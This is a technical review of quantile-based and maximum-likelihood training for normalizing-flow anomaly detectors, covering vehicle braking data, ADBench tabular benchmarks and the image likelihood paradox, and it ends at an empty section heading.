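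The braking data consist of 164 profiles recorded from two drivers in two Hyundai electric cars, the IONIQ5 and the GV80EV, between August 2023 and May 2024. Each profile comes from a stretch of straight driving in which the driver had released the accelerator and pressed the brake. Experts at the company labelled the profiles by hand. Between 53% and 67% of the profiles are anomalies, depending on the car and driver, but training used only normal ones.

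GDFlow turns each window of sensor readings into a vector using neural controlled differential equations and a learned graph of how the sensors relate to one another. The equations treat the readings as a continuous path rather than separate steps. A flow then estimates the vector's density, and training uses QuantOD's loss.

The closest rival is MTGFLOW, another flow for time series, which has no quantile loss. Lee and colleagues compared the two in two ways. In the first, training and test data come from the same car and driver, and the AUROC is an average over many hyperparameter settings. In the second, the test uses a combination of car and driver that was absent from training:

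| Test data | Same car and driver, MTGFLOW | Same car and driver, GDFlow | New combination, MTGFLOW | New combination, GDFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IONIQ5, driver 1 | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.604 |
| IONIQ5, driver 2 | 0.727 | 0.743 | 0.773 | 0.806 |
| GV80EV, driver 1 | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.216 | 0.955 |
| GV80EV, driver 2 | 0.641 | 0.659 | 0.559 | 0.608 |

GDFlow is ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, but six of those leads are between 0.01 and 0.05. The seventh, larger lead is on the GV80EV with driver 1, where MTGFLOW ranks most anomalies as more normal than the normal data. This is the smallest dataset, with only 15 profiles, and every experiment used one fixed random seed, so another seed could give quite different results.

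Lee and colleagues also report F1 scores, but these are a poor guide because a whole anomalous stretch counts as found if the detector flags any part of it, and the threshold is the one that gives the best F1. When training and test data come from the same car and driver, another competing method, M2N2, has an F1 above 0.99 on all four datasets but an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

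The small number of profiles is a particular problem for a quantile loss. Only seven of the 15 profiles for the GV80EV and driver 1 are normal, and training used half of that data. Training windows also start just one time step apart, so neighbouring windows are almost identical. The lowest 5% of a batch may therefore come mostly from one braking event, and the model would learn its boundary from that event.

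### Removing the quantile loss from GDFlow

GDFlow, unlike QuantOD, comes with a numerical comparison of training with and without the quantile. Lee and colleagues ran it on four public time series instead of the driving data. Two come from server machines and two from spacecraft, and Lee and colleagues picked them because their data shift over time. The version without the quantile presumably uses the ordinary mean. These are the AUROCs, with the learning rate that GDFlow used on each dataset:

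| Dataset | Learning rate | GDFlow | Without the quantile | MTGFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server machine 1-4 | 0.03 | 0.932 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| Server machine 2-1 | 0.003 | 0.788 | 0.500 | 0.754 |
| Spacecraft, MSL P-15 | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.493 | 0.482 |
| Spacecraft, SMAP T-3 | 0.0001 | 0.801 | 0.783 | 0.775 |

The differences on the first three datasets are large, up to 0.48, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the quantile function is crucial for stable training. But a detector that gives every input the same score gets an AUROC of exactly 0.500, and they note that the version without the quantile function classed all the server data as normal. The comparison there is therefore with a model that failed to train. MTGFLOW reached 0.881 and 0.754 on the same machines, so a flow without a quantile loss can learn from these data.

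The learning rate is one possible cause of the failures. The version without the quantile worked only on the dataset with by far the smallest learning rate, and Lee and colleagues don't mention choosing new learning rates for that version. A rate of 0.1 or 0.03 is high for a flow (QuantOD used 0.00009). If the settings suited the quantile loss but not the mean, the test shows only that the two losses need different settings, not that one is better.

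Another possible cause is the encoder, which turns sensor readings into vectors. QuantOD freezes its classifier to prevent collapse, but GDFlow trains its encoder together with the flow, and its density formula accounts only for the volume change in the flow. Training could therefore lower either loss by squeezing all the vectors together. The quantile loss doesn't reliably prevent failure. When Lee and colleagues kept it but replaced the differential equations with a recurrent network, AUROC on the two server machines was 0.528 and 0.503.

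SMAP T-3 is the only dataset on which both versions clearly trained. There, the quantile loss raises the AUROC by 0.018 with the full model and by 0.021 with the recurrent network. The most informative estimate of the loss's effect in these experiments is therefore about 0.02, but it comes from one dataset and one seed. The ablation doesn't report FPR95, which might have shown a larger effect.

Even this estimate may be too favourable. GDFlow's learning rate, window length and value of q (from 0.01 to 0.1) were set separately for each of the four datasets, without a validation set, while MTGFLOW used one configuration for all four. For the driving data, Lee and colleagues kept the epoch with the best F1, which requires labelled anomalies. A user who has only normal data can't choose the settings for each dataset or the best epoch in this way.

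Lee and colleagues report no such ablation for the driving data, so it is unclear whether GDFlow's lead there came from the quantile loss, the differential equations or the tuning. They said they had tested GDFlow in real vehicle systems and planned to deploy it in the Genesis GV90 by March 2026.

### Current image benchmarks leave out quantile-trained flows

The AAAI conference published *Quantile-Based Maximum Likelihood Training for Outlier Detection* in March 2024. Larger comparisons have appeared since, but the main ones from 2026 don't include its method, QuantOD. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger used OpenOOD to test 21 detectors on 56 versions of a ResNet-50 classifier. Like QuantOD, all 21 work with a finished classifier, but none is a normalizing flow. Genç and colleagues compared four training objectives, all of which are losses for the classifier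 itself. The CIFAR comparisons in *Mining the Shadows* (2026) cover scores based on the classifier's outputs or on rankings, and don't include a flow either.

These studies suggest that a convincing test of QuantOD would need several types of outlier and several pairings of classifier and detector. Krumpl and colleagues used 56 existing classifiers that differ only in how they were trained, and did not train any for outlier detection themselves. They then measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explains. The type of outlier explains 34%. The pairing of classifier and detector explains another 21%, far more than either the classifier or the detector alone. Even SCALE, the detector with the best average rank, ranked only about fifth of 21 on a typical model.

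The published results for QuantOD cover two classifier designs, one of them tested on only a single outlier set. Its large drop with ResNet18 is the kind of interaction that Krumpl and colleagues describe. They also found that strong regularisation during training, such as blending pairs of images, compresses the features and makes normal data and outliers overlap more. Detectors based on distances or feature statistics were generally more stable than those that depend on the size of particular activations. A flow's density might be similarly stable, but nobody has tested it across such a range of classifiers.

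The loss that detects outliers best on CIFAR-10 may not be the best on other datasets. Genç and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 five times with each loss. On CIFAR-10, a ranking-based loss had the best AUROC on far outliers, at 92.34%, compared with 90.98% for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the ranking-based loss scored 77.68% and cross-entropy scored 80.46%. Cross-entropy was the most consistent overall. QuantOD's advantage also shrank on CIFAR-100, though possibly for a different reason.

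Recent detectors give a rough idea of the competition. These are AUROCs on OpenOOD with CIFAR-10 as the normal data:

- *Perturb and Correct* (2026), which builds an ensemble from one trained network without retraining it, reaches 91.55% on near outliers and 95.09% on far ones.
- *AOE* (2026), which trains the classifier with real outliers as well as normal data, reaches 95.64% and 97.04%.
- *TINS* (2026), which uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, reaches 92.34% on CIFAR-100, one of the two near sets.

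QuantOD averages 95.4% on the three far sets it shares with OpenOOD. This is close to *Perturb and Correct*, although the classifiers differ and OpenOOD's average also includes MNIST. So QuantOD still looks competitive on far outliers among methods that use only normal data, but its performance on near outliers is unknown.

Better features can make far outliers very easy to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, *TINS* reports an FPR95 of 2.90% on far outliers and 33.44% on near ones. QuantOD's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 67.90%, measured with partly different outliers and a much smaller network, but no choice of loss in its experiments changed the results by nearly as much as the gap between the two papers.

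Detectors still perform poorly on harder tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds its outliers from images in the ImageNet validation set and tests 21 detectors on several classifiers. The lowest FPR95 for any pairing of detector and classifier is 64.4%. For every classifier, a detector from the Mahalanobis family is either the best or within 2.3 points of the best. The study also removed unsuitable images from 11 existing outlier datasets, which lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. Errors in the test data can therefore shift FPR95 by ten points, about as much as switching from NICE to Glow does in QuantOD.

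## How well does plain likelihood do on broad recent benchmarks?

On the broadest recent benchmark of tabular data, a flow trained by ordinary maximum likelihood beat every rival on average. Kim and colleagues used ADBench, a public collection of 47 tabular datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and network security. They trained a NICE flow on half of the normal data in each dataset, then tested it on the other half together with all the anomalies. They repeated this ten times and compared the flow's log density with the scores of 13 other detectors, six classical and seven based on deep learning. These are the results for the flow and six of the rivals:

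| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean AUPRC | Average rank among 14 | Datasets where it ranked 9th or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, maximum likelihood | 0.858 | 0.640 | 3.7 | 6% |
| DRL | 0.836 | 0.612 | 5.0 | 9% |
| ICL | 0.821 | 0.617 | 5.7 | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.817 | 0.561 | 6.1 | 26% |
| Isolation forest | 0.801 | 0.506 | 6.2 | 21% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.769 | 0.539 | 7.7 | 49% |
| One-class SVM | 0.656 | 0.383 | 10.3 | 77% |

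DRL and ICL are neural networks that learn a representation of each table row. The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alerts that are correct and recall is the share of anomalies found.

The last column shows what Kim and colleagues call the failure ratio. The flow's 6% corresponds to three datasets, Lymphography, WBC and WDBC. The flow nearly solves all three, with an AUROC above 0.97 on each and less than 0.025 below the best rival's. The datasets are also small, with about 70 to 180 normal training samples each, so the flow may have overfitted slightly.

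RealNVP averaged 0.848, below NICE but ahead of all 13 competing methods. A third type of flow, the masked autoregressive flow, trained stably on only seven datasets, and NICE had a higher AUROC than it did on five of them.

ADBench also includes ten sets of embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes from images or text. Kim and colleagues compared the flow with six of the deep detectors on these sets, and the flow came first on nine. Its AUROC was 0.953 on CIFAR-10, against 0.941 for the runner-up, and 0.910 on MVTec AD, against 0.887. It did poorly on SVHN, at 0.584, and on the imdb film reviews, at 0.501, which is no better than guessing. The best rival scores were also low, at 0.577 on SVHN and 0.540 on imdb, so the embeddings probably carry little information about what makes an input anomalous in these two sets.

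### How much did the tuning help?

Kim and colleagues chose each detector's settings by trying several combinations on all 47 datasets and keeping the one with the highest average AUROC. This requires labels for the test anomalies, which a user with only normal data doesn't have, so the scores are somewhat optimistic for every detector with settings to tune.

The search also covered more combinations of settings for some detectors than for others. It covered 27 each for the flow and DRL, nine for Deep SVDD, and two for the one-class support vector machine. Two of the classical methods have no settings.

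A second version of the experiment used the best settings for each dataset. The flow's average rose by only 0.012, to 0.869, while DRL's rose by 0.023, to 0.860. This cut the flow's lead from 0.021 to less than 0.010. The flow's failure ratio rose to 11%, compared with 6% for DRL. Deep SVDD and the one-class support vector machine also improved, but only to 0.805 and 0.665.

Requiring one setting for all datasets evidently favours the flow. This is partly fair, because someone without labelled anomalies to tune on benefits from a method that is insensitive to its settings. But the flow's lead over the best modern rivals is small enough that another tuning protocol could remove it. Its lead over the one-class methods is much larger.

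### Is this evidence against training for the boundary?

The benchmark shows that a detector can do well without a boundary-focused loss. It is weaker evidence that such a loss does badly, because it did not include OneFlow or QuantOD, and neither of the two one-class methods it tested is a good substitute for them.

Kim and colleagues used the version of Deep SVDD that averages over all training samples, as maximum likelihood does. For a flow such as NICE, the two losses differ mainly in the determinant term. The gap of 0.089 between the flow and Deep SVDD therefore reflects the use of invertible networks and the determinant more than the choice between a mean and a quantile.

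The one-class support vector machine is trained to find a boundary, but its settings here were odd, so its AUROC of 0.656 is a poor guide to what a well-tuned version could achieve. The search only compared a linear kernel with a Gaussian one, and the linear kernel won. The preprocessing had subtracted each feature's median, which put the origin in the middle of the data, and the flat surface of a linear kernel cannot separate the data from an origin there. Even a well-placed flat surface would accept every point on one side, however far from the data. The search also did not cover the kernel width or the parameter ν, the two settings that Thomas and colleagues found to matter most.

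AUROC is also the wrong metric for detecting the main benefit of a quantile loss, which should appear at one threshold. AUPRC is slightly better suited because it depends heavily on the inputs with the most anomalous scores. The flow also has the best average AUPRC, but methods with similar AUROCs can have very different AUPRCs on a single dataset. On backdoor, a dataset of network traffic, the flow's AUROC is 0.934 and DRL's is 0.954, but their AUPRCs are 0.569 and 0.894. A user who could investigate only a few alerts would find DRL far more useful. Nobody has tested whether training the same flow for a quantile would close such a gap.

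Finally, the training data were clean, but one argument for quantile training is that it can ignore hidden anomalies. Kim and colleagues also tested contamination on three datasets by adding anomalies equal to 5% of the normal training samples. The flow's AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.875 on annthyroid, from 0.917 to 0.862 on cardio and from 0.926 to 0.901 on letter. These losses are moderate but larger than the flow's average lead over DRL on clean data. A flow trained with a quantile loss might have lost less or started from a lower score.

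### What counts as a counterintuitive failure?

Flows trained on images sometimes give anomalies a higher density than normal data, and Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to know how often this happens with tabular data. They defined failure relative to the performance of rival detectors, because an AUROC below 0.5, the obvious sign of the problem, can also mean that the dataset is hard for any detector.

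Let A₀ be the AUROC of the likelihood score and A₁, ..., A_k those of the k rivals. A counterintuitive failure occurs if

$$\frac{\#\{i: A_i>A_0\}}{k}>\beta \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{i:\,A_i>A_0}(A_i-A_0)>\gamma.$$

To meet the definition, a large enough share of the rivals (β) must beat the likelihood, each by a clear margin (γ). None of the 47 datasets met it at any tested values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and γ from 0.3 to 0.6.

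The minimum in the second condition makes the definition very hard to meet, because one bad detector in the comparison can keep a failure from being counted. Suppose the likelihood has an AUROC of 0.10, twelve rivals score 0.90 and the thirteenth scores 0.11. Almost any user would call this a failure of the likelihood, but the definition doesn't count it because the smallest gap is 0.01.

Kim and colleagues also tried the mean gap and the largest gap in place of the smallest, and again found no failures. No rival beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any of the 47 datasets, so no dataset could have counted as a failure at a threshold of 0.3 or more.

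The largest deficit, 0.166, is better evidence than the definition because it means the flow never failed catastrophically where another detector succeeded. That deficit occurred on yeast, where the flow's AUROC was 0.465 and Deep SVDD's was 0.632. Yeast is also the only dataset on which the flow did worse than guessing. Seven of the 13 other detectors beat it there, but eight also scored below 0.5, so the dataset is hard for most methods. Yeast would count as a failure under a looser rule, which requires that most other detectors beat the flow and that the best does so by more than 0.1.

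Reversed rankings are rare in these tables, but weak results are more common. The flow's AUROC was below 0.6 on four other datasets, including ALOI, where it scored 0.548 and the local outlier factor scored 0.697. On landsat, a set of satellite measurements, the flow scored 0.654 and DRL scored 0.784. A likelihood-trained flow can therefore still be the wrong choice for a particular dataset.

### Does low dimension explain the good results?

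Kim and colleagues suggest that likelihood works better on tables than on images because tables have fewer features and because those features depend less on one another.

The argument about dimension starts from the average log density that a model gives to normal data and to anomalies. Let P be the distribution of the normal data and Q that of the anomalies. If the model equals P exactly, the difference between the two averages is

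$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+H(Q)-H(P),$$

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is never negative, so the difference can be negative only if the anomalies are less spread out than the normal data. In that case, the anomalies can cluster where the normal density is high, and even a perfect density model ranks them as more normal than the normal data.

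If the features are independent, each contributes its own term to the difference, and the terms add up. The sum grows in proportion to the number of features, but the random variation in log density grows only with the square root of that number. A small effect in each feature can thus become a large one overall. For example, suppose every feature of the normal data follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the anomalies have the same mean but a slightly different standard deviation. A perfect density model then has these AUROCs:

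| Number of features | Anomalies with standard deviation 0.9 | Anomalies with standard deviation 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.83 |

The relative spread of the anomalies determines whether plain likelihood detects them well or poorly, and adding features amplifies either result.

An experiment with compressed images supports this. Kim and colleagues reduced CIFAR-100 images to between 30 and 1,024 components, trained RealNVP on them, and used the less varied SVHN images as anomalies. AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. When the datasets swapped roles, AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.862. But an AUROC of 0.349 is below 0.5, so the ranking is still reversed, and 16 of ADBench's 47 tables have more than 30 features. Low dimension alone therefore can't explain why almost none of the tables shows a reversal. Presumably, the anomalies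 in most of these tables are not concentrated in the dense part of the normal data.

The study's general theorem is weaker than the example. It proves only that a lower bound on the difference falls as features are added, so the difference itself could stay the same. Proving that the difference falls requires the stronger assumption that the condition for a reversal holds in every feature.

The evidence from high-dimensional tables is mixed too. InternetAds has 1,555 features, the most in ADBench. After compression to 500 components, the flow's AUROC was 0.818, and dropping a tenth of the components raised it to 0.858. This fits the theory, but the flow scored even higher, 0.875, with all 1,555 features. In another test, the flow had to separate two Gaussians that differed only in their means, and its AUROC fell towards 0.5 in thousands of dimensions. The decline disappeared when the network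 used a different activation function, so dimension can't be the only cause.

Kim and colleagues measured how strongly each dataset's features depend on one another. They estimated the dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and divided it by the number of features. Strong dependence gives a low ratio. The ratio is at most 0.02 for four image datasets, but 0.39 for landsat, 0.70 for magicgamma and 0.81 for waveform.

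They then found that, of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. They give no matching figure for the 19 tables on which it ranked first or second, so the 82% doesn't show that a low ratio goes with a poor rank. The flow came first on the fraud dataset even though the estimated intrinsic dimension there is 4 for 29 features, a ratio of 0.14. It also had its highest embedding score on the CIFAR-10 embeddings, whose ratio of about 0.04 is much closer to that of the images than to that of landsat. Dependence between features may well contribute to failures on images, but this ratio is a poor predictor of when a flow will work.

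### Density, diffusion and distance in a larger comparison

A second study, *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), compared 45 detectors on the same 47 datasets, using the same kind of split and five random seeds. Its new detector, TCCM, had the best average rank for AUROC, at 5.7, followed by DTE-NonParametric, LUNAR and kernel density estimation.

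TCCM borrows from flow matching, a way of training generative models, but doesn't estimate a density. A neural network receives an input z and a time t, and training teaches it to output −z for normal data at every time. The score of a new input is the length of the network's error,

$$\lVert f(z,t)+z\rVert,$$

at a fixed time. Inputs unlike the training data should produce larger errors. DTE-NonParametric comes from research on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. It uses distances to the training points to estimate how much noise an input appears to contain. LUNAR trains a neural network on the distances to an input's nearest neighbours.

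None of these four detectors trains for a chosen quantile. TCCM averages its loss over all the training samples, and a kernel density estimate weights every sample equally. A one-class support vector machine with ν = 1 has the same score as the kernel density estimate, so the estimate's high rank suggests that kernels did not cause the support vector machine's poor result in the study by Kim and colleagues.

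The comparison is less informative about flows. The only normalizing flow among the 45 detectors is a planar flow, a 2015 design, and Li and colleagues discuss OneFlow without testing it. They also gave TCCM some advantage by choosing its number of training epochs for each dataset, using a rule that needs no labels, while running all its rivals with default settings. Even so, when they divided the datasets into four groups by size and dimension, DTE-NonParametric had a better average AUROC rank than TCCM in three of them.

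TCCM's clearer advantage is speed. It scored the census dataset, which has about 299,000 rows and 500 features, in a few seconds on one processor core. DTE-NonParametric took 48,942 seconds, or more than 13 hours, because it compares each input with the training data. Kernel density estimation does the same and was on average almost 5,000 times slower than TCCM at scoring. A flow avoids these comparisons because it scores an input with one pass through the network.

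Li and colleagues also added anomalies to the training data of TCCM and ten of its strongest rivals. Most detectors got worse as contamination rose, sometimes substantially. The strong average ranks therefore apply to clean training data, as in the other ADBench study.

### A density estimator that needs no training on the user's data

In-context density estimation removes the need to fit a model to each dataset. In *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026) trained a single transformer, ICED, on a stream of artificial datasets whose true densities they knew. ICED takes a table of normal data together with the inputs to score and returns an estimated log density for each input, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. It has no settings to tune, so users don't have to choose them without labelled anomalies.

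The artificial datasets have between 2 and 50 features. Each starts as a mixture of Gaussians or of heavier-tailed distributions, and some then pass through a random flow, which changes their shape while keeping the exact density known. Training also includes inputs with a few altered features, so that the transformer learns what lies just outside the data.

Two of the three researchers, Tabor and Śmieja, also worked on OneFlow, but ICED's loss has almost the opposite emphasis. Where the density is high, ICED must match the true log density. Where it is very low, ICED only has to keep its estimate below the normal range, because the exact depth of the tail is hard to learn and rarely useful. A further term penalises any pair of inputs that ICED puts in the wrong order:

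$$\ell = \log\bigl(1+e^{-(\hat y_j-\hat y_k)}\bigr),$$

where ŷ is the estimated log density and input j has a higher true density than input k. OneFlow, by contrast, does little to order the inputs on either side of its boundary. Marszałek and colleagues report that one fixed version of ICED is competitive with the strongest specialised methods in density estimation, OOD detection, anomaly detection and data augmentation. The ranking term suits a user who may change the threshold later, but like the ADBench studies, this work doesn't compare a density-based score with a quantile-trained one at a fixed false alarm rate.

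## Can a quantile objective fix the cases where anomalies get high likelihood?

A quantile objective probably cannot fix these cases on its own. A flow trained on images can assign a higher density to unrelated images than to the normal data, so it ranks the anomalies as more normal. A quantile loss targets the low-density edge of the normal data, but these anomalies have high density.

In the best-known case, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on the pixels of CIFAR-10 (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*). They measured density in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of pixel values, so fewer bits mean a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits and SVHN house numbers 2.389. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so this gap makes the density of a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical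 CIFAR-10 test image.

Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST likewise gave MNIST digits a higher density than clothing. Two other kinds of generative model failed on the same pairs of datasets. Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density, so the failure runs in only one direction. Averaging five flows made no difference, and the gap was present throughout training, so early stopping wouldn't have prevented it.

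Kim and colleagues cite an AUROC of 6.4% for Glow with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN's house numbers as the anomalies. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) reports this later measurement. No low-density cut-off can correct this ranking. If the log densities of both datasets follow Gaussians of equal width, then at this AUROC a detector that flags the lowest 5% of normal images catches fewer than one house number in 10,000. To catch half of them, it would have to flag 98% of the normal images.

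Flagging high densities instead would give an AUROC of 93.6% here, but it would miss anomalies with very low density. A user with only normal data cannot know whether to flag high or low densities.

### Is the changing volume to blame?

In a general flow, the log density is the sum of a latent term and a volume term. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, but the volume term reversed the order. They then trained a version of Glow with additive coupling, which makes the volume term constant, and SVHN still got higher likelihood. In that version the density depends only on the distance from the latent origin, so the SVHN images must lie closer to the origin than the training images do. OneFlow uses this distance as its score.

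"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" argues that models trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN higher likelihood because SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them. If the log density curves downwards away from the average image, the less varied dataset has the higher average log density. For the additive Glow, a second-order approximation gives this result for any network weights, so it would also hold for weights trained with a quantile loss. The approximation is crude, however, because it describes the whole density by its curvature at one point.

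### The network matters more than the loss

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that the likelihood objective has little influence on the density a model assigns away from the training data. They prove that for any bounded density p, any finite training set and any finite set of outliers, there is another density that matches p on every training point and is as high as we like on the outliers.

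The proof leaves the density unchanged inside balls around the training points, which are small enough to hold at most half the probability. It moves the rest, which is at least half, into tiny balls around the outliers. If these balls have a total volume of 1/(2c) and the probability is spread evenly over them, the density there is at least c.

The same argument applies to the quantile losses. QuantOD's loss depends only on the densities of training samples, so it is the same for both models. OneFlow's loss is a volume, but a region can include a finite set of outliers through arbitrarily thin extensions that add almost no volume. Neither loss rules out the bad solution, so the network's built-in tendencies and the training procedure determine which solution is found.

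For coupling flows on images, these tendencies favour smooth pictures. If a layer can predict the pixels it transforms, it can subtract the prediction and multiply the small remainder by a large factor. The latent point stays near the origin, and the large factor raises the density. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a layer given every other pixel predicts the rest well, whether the image shows a house number or a horse. Later layers can also recover information that earlier layers stored in other parts of the image.

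Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by keeping the likelihood objective and narrowing the small networks inside the coupling layers, so that these networks could no longer copy local detail. RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST then gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. When they trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the ranking improved, but SVHN still got a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA. They also trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and these flows separated the two. Flows can therefore tell the datasets apart, but ordinary training doesn't produce this separation.

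Results on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST from three kinds of flow point the same way:

- Glow, trained by likelihood, reversed the ranking.
- A residual flow, also trained by likelihood, reached an AUROC of 0.880 in the experiments of Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*.
- NICE, in the OneFlow experiments, flagged about nine in ten of the digits with either loss.

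Image preparation differed between these studies, so the comparison is rough. Still, changing the network turned failure into success, while changing the loss on NICE moved the result by three points.

### High density where there is almost no data

Another explanation is that a region can have high density but contain very little probability. Morningstar and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. Its density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell, called the typical set, about 55.4 from the origin. On this explanation, images of house numbers get high likelihood because they fall in the region the shell encloses, where density is higher but samples almost never land.

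A minimum-volume set also includes the middle. The ball that holds 95% of the samples has a radius of about 56.6. To leave out the centre, we could accept only the shell between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the radius, which also holds 95%. Removing the centre reduces the volume by practically nothing, because almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, but the outer radius has to grow by 0.2. As a result, the shell has more than 100,000 times the volume of the ball. OneFlow would therefore choose the ball, including its empty middle.

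A typicality test flags images whose log density is unusually high or low. It changes only the score, so it can be added to a flow trained with either loss. It fails when the anomalies have ordinary densities. In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2020), doubling the contrast of the SVHN images made their likelihoods coincide with those of CIFAR-10. Neither a one-sided nor a two-sided test on the likelihood could then detect the SVHN images, even though they still showed house numbers.

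Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation, which requires images of house numbers to be possible, though very rare, samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution. They find it more plausible that the distribution would never produce one, however many samples were drawn. If so, these images have zero density under the true distribution, a perfect model would always detect them, and the failure must come from errors in the fitted density.

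A flow can give anomalies a higher density than normal images even if it wrongly assigns them very little probability. Suppose it puts 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of its probability on images of house numbers, and these occupy a volume 10¹¹⁰⁰ times smaller than the CIFAR-10 images do. The density of the house numbers is then 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times higher. In 3,072 dimensions, a factor of 2.3 per dimension is enough to produce this difference in volume.

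Maximum likelihood hardly penalises this mistake, because it lowers the density of the training images by a fraction of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The 5% quantile of the log densities is just as insensitive, and including the house numbers would enlarge OneFlow's region by a fraction of 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰. If model error is why anomalies get high likelihood, a quantile loss penalises that error no more than maximum likelihood does.

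### Simple images and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, attribute the reversal to the same entropy effect that Kim and colleagues discuss for tables. For normal data P, anomalies Q and any fitted density p_θ with distribution P_θ, the average log density of the normal data exceeds that of the anomalies by KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P). This difference can be negative when CIFAR-10 is the normal data and SVHN the anomalies, because CIFAR-10 is more varied and so presumably has higher entropy. A reversed average guarantees that most pairs of one normal image and one anomaly are reversed only if the gap is large enough. If the gap is five times the standard deviation of the difference in log density between the two images in a random pair, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at least 96% of pairs are in the wrong order.

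The formula holds for any density model, whatever loss trained it. Training can change the two divergences but not the entropies, which depend only on the data. This explanation does not rule out model error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that if the two datasets did not overlap at all and the model were perfect, KL(Q‖P_θ) would be infinite and the anomalies would get no density. Flows evidently do give anomalies density, so imperfect fit is probably part of the problem.

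### Even a perfect density depends on the coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes a problem with density-based detection that better models cannot fix. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about an input, so it shouldn't affect whether the input is an anomaly. But by the change-of-variables formula, it can change the input's density.

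Minimum-volume sets have the same weakness, because volume changes too. Suppose the logarithm of a payment follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the median payment is €100. We can look for the smallest interval that holds 95% of payments on either scale:

| Scale on which length is measured | Smallest interval with 95% of payments | Payment of €5 | Payment of €600 |
|---|---|---|---|
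| Logarithm of the amount | €14 to €710 | Flagged | Accepted |
| Amount in euros | €2.60 to €519 | Accepted | Flagged |

Both answers are exactly right for their own scale, and the data can't settle which scale to use.

Another change of coordinates leaves no unique smallest set. Let F be the distribution function of a continuous one-dimensional variable X, and replace each value x with u = F(x), its percentile as a number between 0 and 1. The new variable is uniform, because P(F(X) ≤ u) = u. A set's probability now equals its length, so every set that holds 95% of the data has length 0.95.

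The cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian maps the usual region from −1.96 to 1.96 to the interval from 0.025 to 0.975. It maps the half-line below 1.645 to the interval from 0 to 0.95, which has the same length. Leaving out only the most ordinary values, which map to the interval from 0.475 to 0.525, also gives a set with a total length of 0.95. In several dimensions, the triangular maps that Wang and colleagues used for novelty detection also make the data uniform.

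Le Lan and Dinh also prove that stretching a single coordinate can give the density almost any values. For any reasonable region that holds 95% of the data, we can choose coordinates in which the density is 1 inside the region and 0.1 outside, with a thin transition between. By the theorem on density level sets, that region is then the minimum-volume set, apart from the transition. OneFlow's target could therefore be nearly any such region, depending on the coordinates.

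Le Lan and Dinh argue that the usual coordinates are arbitrary even if nobody chose them to make detection fail, because pixel values depend on the camera and on later processing. If anomalies have exactly zero density, as Zhang and colleagues assume for house numbers, they have zero density in every coordinate system. But adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive.

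### What can a quantile loss change?

A quantile loss can improve the boundary close to the normal data, which helps detect anomalies that the representation places just outside that boundary. The loss doesn't determine the representation, and it gives little control over regions far from the training samples.

A quantile objective might even improve the AUROC without improving detection. If the model has unlimited flexibility, QuantOD's loss leads to a flat density inside the boundary. If all the house numbers lie inside, they tie with 95% of the CIFAR-10 images instead of outranking them. The AUROC then rises from 0.064 to 0.475, but the detector still accepts every house number. This failure would be visible in the FPR95, which stays at 100%.

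The OneFlow and QuantOD experiments don't include the direct test, which would use CIFAR-10 pixels with SVHN as the outliers. QuantOD succeeded on that pair of datasets, but it used classifier features instead of pixels.

### Changing the score

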